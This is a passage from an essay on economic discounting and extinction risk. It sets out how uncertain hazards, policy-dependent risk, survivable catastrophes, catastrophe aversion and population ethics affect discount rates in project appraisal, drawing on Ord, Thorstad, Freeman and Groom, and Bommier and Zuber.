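The rate falls because survival is evidence that the hazard is low. A society facing a 1% annual hazard has a 37% chance of lasting a century, while one facing 0.01% has a 99% chance. If society survives for a century, the probability that it faces the lower hazard rises from 50% to 73%. After 500 years it is above 99%. People in the distant future can benefit from a project only if society survives until then, in which case the hazard was probably low. Uncertainty also lengthens the expected future, from about 200 years at the average hazard to 5,050 years, the average of the 100 years expected at the higher hazard and the 10,000 expected at the lower one.

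The effective rate falls more slowly when the possible hazards are closer together. If the tournament's two medians were equally likely values of a permanent hazard, the effective rate would be 0.046% over a century, almost exactly their average, and would take 10,000 years to fall to 0.02%.

The economist Martin Weitzman published a parallel result about interest rates in 1998. If the right discount rate is constant but unknown, and a planner averages the discount factors that the possible rates imply, the effective rate declines over time towards the lowest of them. Whether the planner should average discount factors is open to dispute. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a planner who averages the future values of projects, instead of their present values, gets a rate that rises towards the highest possible rate. Most participants in the later debate supported something like Weitzman's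 conclusion, for differing reasons. The puzzle doesn't arise with extinction, because averaging the survival probabilities is how one calculates the chance of surviving when the hazard is unknown.

In the appendix on discounting in *The Precipice*, Ord sets pure time preference to zero and accepts only the catastrophe rate as a reason to discount welfare. Since that rate may fall, and nobody knows how far, he concludes that the discount rate should decline over time and that we should discount the long-term future as if we lived in the safest of the worlds we find plausible.

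This is correct as a limit, but the effective rate can take a very long time to approach it. If the planner in the example instead gives the 0.01% hazard a probability of only 1%, and the 1% hazard the other 99%, the effective rate over a century is 0.98%, close to the 1% it would be if the safer world were impossible. The rate is still 0.47% over 1,000 years, and it falls to 0.015% only over 100,000 years.

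## When does treating extinction risk as a discount rate go wrong?

Adding an extinction hazard h to the discount rate is a shortcut that gives the right answer if the hazard stays the same whatever the planner does, the catastrophe leaves nobody alive, and the planner cares only about expected total welfare. Critics have challenged all three conditions, and one has also asked why extinction should be the only kind of failure that counts.

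### Policies that change the risk

Suppose a government spends money on laboratory safety to make an engineered pandemic less likely to wipe out humanity. In the expected total ∫ S(t)·w(t) dt, this spending raises S(t), the chance that society survives to time t, but barely changes w(t), its welfare if it does survive. An appraiser who has already fixed S(t) at e^(−ht) will count the cost of the spending but none of the benefit.

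Freeman and Groom, drawing on Dasgupta, point out that putting the hazard into the discount rate replaces uncertainty about whether people will exist with a fixed schedule of weights. They accept this for a small background risk that policy can't affect. They conclude that the planner should model the hazard directly if policy affects the risk, or if the risk changes over time or varies with consumption.

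The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, does so with a simple model taken from Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value happens afterwards. The future is then worth

(1 − r)·v + (1 − r)²·v + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival secures this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. So the policy is worth

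f·r × v/r = f·v.

The level of risk cancels out because a higher r gives the policy more risk to remove but also shortens the future that the policy protects, and these two effects exactly offset each other. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value whether humanity faces a risk of 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000 in every century. Removing one percentage point of risk, however, is worth less when the risk is high. It is worth 0.05v if r is 20% and 0.5v if r is 2%.

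Halving this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. If the risk falls after this century to Ord's natural level of 1 in 10,000, survival secures about 10,000 centuries' value instead of six. Halving the risk raises the chance of survival by one in twelve, so it is worth a twelfth of that, or about 833 centuries. This value falls quickly as the dangerous period gets longer, because people who survive this century still have to survive the rest of the period. If the 1 in 6 risk lasts for ten centuries before falling, halving it in the first is worth about 162 centuries. If it lasts for fifty, the value is about 0.6 centuries, hardly more than if the risk never fell.

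Other changes to the model matter less. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, halving a permanent 1 in 6 risk for one century is worth 3v. If every century is instead worth the same, halving the risk in all of them is worth 6v.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly. People who think this century is dangerous usually blame new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful. Space settlements would do little in the near term against engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. Better international cooperation would help, but he argues that it could make governments value risk reduction at most about twenty times more, because several countries already contain at least a twentieth of the world's people. He sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period by enabling one actor to manage the other risks. That is a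 large omission, since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate.

People who want the far future to count for less but can't defend pure time preference can use the same model. With a permanent risk of 20% a century, welfare in a thousand years gets only 11% of full weight. They have to believe that the risk will stay high, but Thorstad notes that they don't need any view about whether dates matter morally.

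None of this is an objection to survival weighting. Thorstad's calculation uses the same expected total and lets the policy change the survival probabilities. Treating extinction risk as a discount rate still works for a railway or a hospital, which hardly affects those probabilities. But if the future could be long, the effect has to be very small. Suppose a railway changes the chance of extinction this century by one in a billion, and the population stays at eight billion. If the 1 in 6 risk recurs every century, the change is worth about 4,800 years of human life. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, the change is worth about 8 million years. No appraiser could detect an effect that small, or even tell whether the railway raises or lowers the risk, so it is reasonable to leave it out. It is not reasonable to leave out the effect on extinction risk when appraising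 nuclear weapons policy or pandemic defence.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Investing for the future is pointless if humanity goes extinct, but more valuable if a disaster leaves people poor. The risk of extinction therefore raises the discount rate, while the risk of such a disaster lowers it.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year. Let m be the value of an extra pound after the catastrophe, relative to its value if the catastrophe had not happened. The risk multiplies the expected value of a guaranteed pound by (1 − p) + p·m, so the discount rate changes by

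−ln(1 − p + p·m), or roughly p·(1 − m).

After extinction an extra pound is worth nothing, so m is 0 and a 1% annual chance of extinction adds about 1 point to the rate. If a disaster instead halves consumption permanently, m is 2^μ. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound does the survivors about 2.4 times as much good as it would have without the disaster, so a 1% annual chance lowers the rate by about 1.4 points. Freeman and Groom's version of the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 2.375% before any allowance for disasters. The extinction risk would raise this to about 3.4%, and the risk of halved consumption would lower it to about 1.0%. A risk of halved consumption three-quarters as large as the risk of extinction would be enough to cancel the extinction risk's effect on the rate.

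The full 1.4-point reduction applies only if g, the growth rate, excludes disaster years. If g is a long-run average that includes them, the μg term already reflects about 0.9 points of the reduction, and only 0.5 remain to subtract. The reduction also requires a lasting loss of consumption. If consumption recovers within a year or two, as it largely did after Covid, only the benefits that arrive in those years become more valuable.

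Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 points, from a plausible range of zero to one. That is a reasonable judgement, but British history alone would support somewhat less. They find only five years between 1831 and 2025 in which consumption per person fell by more than 5% (1916, 1917, 1921, 1940 and 2020), with an average fall of about 10%. With μ at 1.25, the formula gives a reduction of about 0.4 points for this record and about 0.9 for the economist Robert Barro's international figures, a 1.7% annual chance of losing 29% of consumption. If the growth forecast already includes the average loss from disasters, the reductions fall to almost zero and 0.2 points respectively.

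That reduction applies to every project. Freeman and Groom recommend a separate reduction for "social insurance" projects, which do the most good in a crisis, such as pandemic preparedness and measures to prevent the largest terrorist attacks. These projects would have a risk premium of −0.5% instead of the usual 1%, and so a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

They illustrate the reasoning with two projects in an economy that has a 2% chance of collapsing within ten years. Each project is expected to yield £100 million in normal times. In a collapse, the first loses £200 million and the second yields £500 million. With μ at 1, the right discount rate is about 3.0% for the first and 1.65% for the second.

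The lower social insurance rates make a large difference over long periods. Both recommended schedules fall in steps after year 30, and a benefit of £1 million in year 100 is worth about £78,000 today on the standard schedule and £339,000 on the social insurance schedule. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rates, so that they could not simply relabel ordinary projects as insurance.

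The old catastrophe-risk term L had the opposite effect, because it also added 1% to the rate for protective projects. One government official who answered Freeman and Groom's survey objected to discounting benefits because a war or systemic shock might prevent them, saying that this neglects "precisely the states of the world where welfare would be lowest". Weitzman had similarly described climate policy in 2007 as a decision about "how much insurance to buy" against a small chance of ruin.

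A defender of extinction discounting can accept all this, because a planner can include separate terms for extinction risk, which still raises the rate, and the risk of survivable disasters, which lowers it. Freeman and Groom accept that a strictly existential risk that policy can't affect could, in principle, have its own adjustment. They leave this adjustment out because its size is so uncertain and because most catastrophes that matter for appraisal are survivable.

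The change of sign makes confusing extinction with existential risk a more serious mistake. Suppose part of Ord's 1 in 6 is the chance of a collapse after which people live on in permanent poverty. Adding the whole figure to the discount rate would then raise the rate for an outcome that should lower it.

### Projects that fail on their own

Mintz-Woo's objection that other kinds of failure should raise the rate too holds exactly in one case. If a dam has a constant 1% chance a year of failing permanently, its expected benefit in year t is B·e^(−0.01t), the same as if the discount rate were one percentage point higher.

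Few projects fail at a constant rate, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance that builders abandon a tunnel during construction, and no chance of failure once it opens. The expected benefit is then 80% of the planned benefit in every later year. Multiplying the planned benefits by 0.8 is much simpler than adjusting the discount rate, because an appraiser would have to add 2.2% a year for benefits in year 10 and 0.2% a year for benefits in year 100.

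Freeman and Groom would have the appraiser handle obsolescence by averaging over possible futures, including one in which new technology makes the project useless. This also lets the appraiser account for running costs that end with the project. The Green Book already tells officials to raise cost estimates and lower benefit estimates to correct for optimism, so adding a general allowance for failure to the discount rate would count some failures twice.

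Mintz-Woo's point does apply to a planner who estimates benefits as though every project will work. That planner's discount rate is too low for those estimates, but it is better to correct the estimates than to raise the rate.

### Aversion to catastrophe

A planner who maximizes the sum of expected welfare is neutral about risks to the future as a whole. If welfare is the same every year, the planner values an even chance that society lasts 100 or 500 years the same as a certain 300 years. Someone averse to catastrophe would prefer the certain 300. In *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, Bommier and Zuber (2008) ask whether such aversion can justify discounting by a planner who treats generations equally.

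A simple case shows how it can. Suppose the planner values a total W of welfare at 1 − e^(−kW). This value levels off as W grows, and it does so faster when k, the planner's aversion to catastrophe, is larger. Welfare is w a year and the extinction hazard is h. In a future that lasts T years, an extra unit of welfare is worth k·e^(−kwT), whatever its date. A unit at time t arrives only if T is greater than t, so its expected value is

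∫ₜ^∞ k·e^(−kwT)·h·e^(−hT) dT, which is proportional to e^(−(h + kw)t).

The planner therefore discounts welfare at h + kw, despite having no preference for earlier dates. Welfare next year occurs in almost every possible future, including the short ones, where the planner values extra welfare most, whereas welfare in year 500 occurs only in long futures, where the planner values extra welfare less because they already contain so much.

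With Stern's hazard of 0.1% and kw at 0.4%, the discount rate on welfare is 0.5%, five times the hazard. This planner would value an even chance of 100 or 500 years the same as 227 years for certain, which is fairly moderate risk aversion.

An impatient planner who adds up welfare, with pure time preference of 0.4% and the same hazard, would make the same choices about hospitals and railways as the catastrophe-averse planner, but different choices about preventing extinction. To remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of immediate extinction, the impatient planner would give up less than one day's worth of everyone's current welfare. The catastrophe-averse planner would give up nearly four days' worth, as would a planner who added up welfare with no time preference. A discount rate of 0.5% therefore isn't enough to determine how much a society should spend on avoiding extinction.

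Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015) make this comparison in *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, using a model of economic growth with a pollutant. They find that both kinds of preference can account for the same economy when pollution brings no risk of collapse. According to *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, when pollution does bring that risk, the treatment of risk aversion greatly affects how much pollution society should prevent.

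Catastrophe aversion implies that curing a headache in year 100 is worth less if humanity goes on to last a million years than if it dies out soon afterwards, although the sufferer's pain is the same. People who accept the extinction argument because they think equal welfare should count equally have good reason to resist this conclusion and keep adding up welfare.

### Protecting the worst-off generation

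Some economists reject the sum altogether. John Roemer criticised it in a later exchange with Dasgupta and favoured a standard that protects the worst-off generation. How extinction risk enters such a standard depends on whether welfare is rising or falling.

Suppose a planner maximises the expected welfare of the worst-off generation that ever lives, and each generation that exists has the same chance of being the last. If welfare rises over time, the first generation is the worst off however long humanity survives, so later generations get no weight and extinction risk makes no difference. If welfare falls over time, the last generation is always the worst off. The chance that a generation is the last is proportional to the chance that it exists, so the planner weights its welfare by the chance that it exists, exactly as a utilitarian would.

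Dasgupta argued in 2008 that concern for the poor needs no separate principle, because a utilitarian who is averse to inequality in consumption already gives more weight to helping them. Greater aversion means a higher μ in the Ramsey rule. Mintz-Woo notes that as μ rises without limit, the utilitarian planner comes to maximise the welfare of the worst off. The utilitarian sum is therefore more flexible than its critics suggest, though at any ordinary value of μ a large enough gain to the rich can still outweigh a loss to the poor.

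### A value for non-existence

A planner who can change the risk of extinction also has to decide how good or bad it is for nobody to exist. This question doesn't arise in an ordinary appraisal because, as Dasgupta explains, adding the same constant to welfare at every date leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But when policies differ in how long society is likely to last, the constant can change the ranking, because a longer future includes it more times.

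Suppose welfare is the logarithm of consumption, as it is when μ is 1, and everyone consumes £20,000 a year. Each person's annual welfare is 9.9 if consumption is measured in pounds, but 3.0 if it is measured in thousands of pounds. Changing the unit makes no difference to the case for a hospital, but it makes an extra year of human survival worth less than a third as much. To avoid this, the planner has to choose a level of consumption at which a life is no better than non-existence, and measure welfare from there. A year at £20,000 is then worth 3.0 if that level is £1,000 a year, but 0.7 if it is £10,000.

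The planner must also decide how much it matters that more people exist. In *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) build a climate model with a trade-off between present consumption and the existence of future generations. They compare policies using a family of "number-dampened" utilitarian views, which multiply average welfare by an amount that can rise more slowly than population.

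These choices can change the recommended policy. The Paris School of Economics' *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?* describes a model that compares rising emissions with warming limits of 3°C and 2°C. A strong preference for larger populations always favoured more ambitious policy, and the strongest preference almost always favoured the 2°C limit, even when the risk of catastrophe was low. But in *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023) found that this preference made almost no difference at either extreme of inequality aversion, where planners supported immediate climate action.
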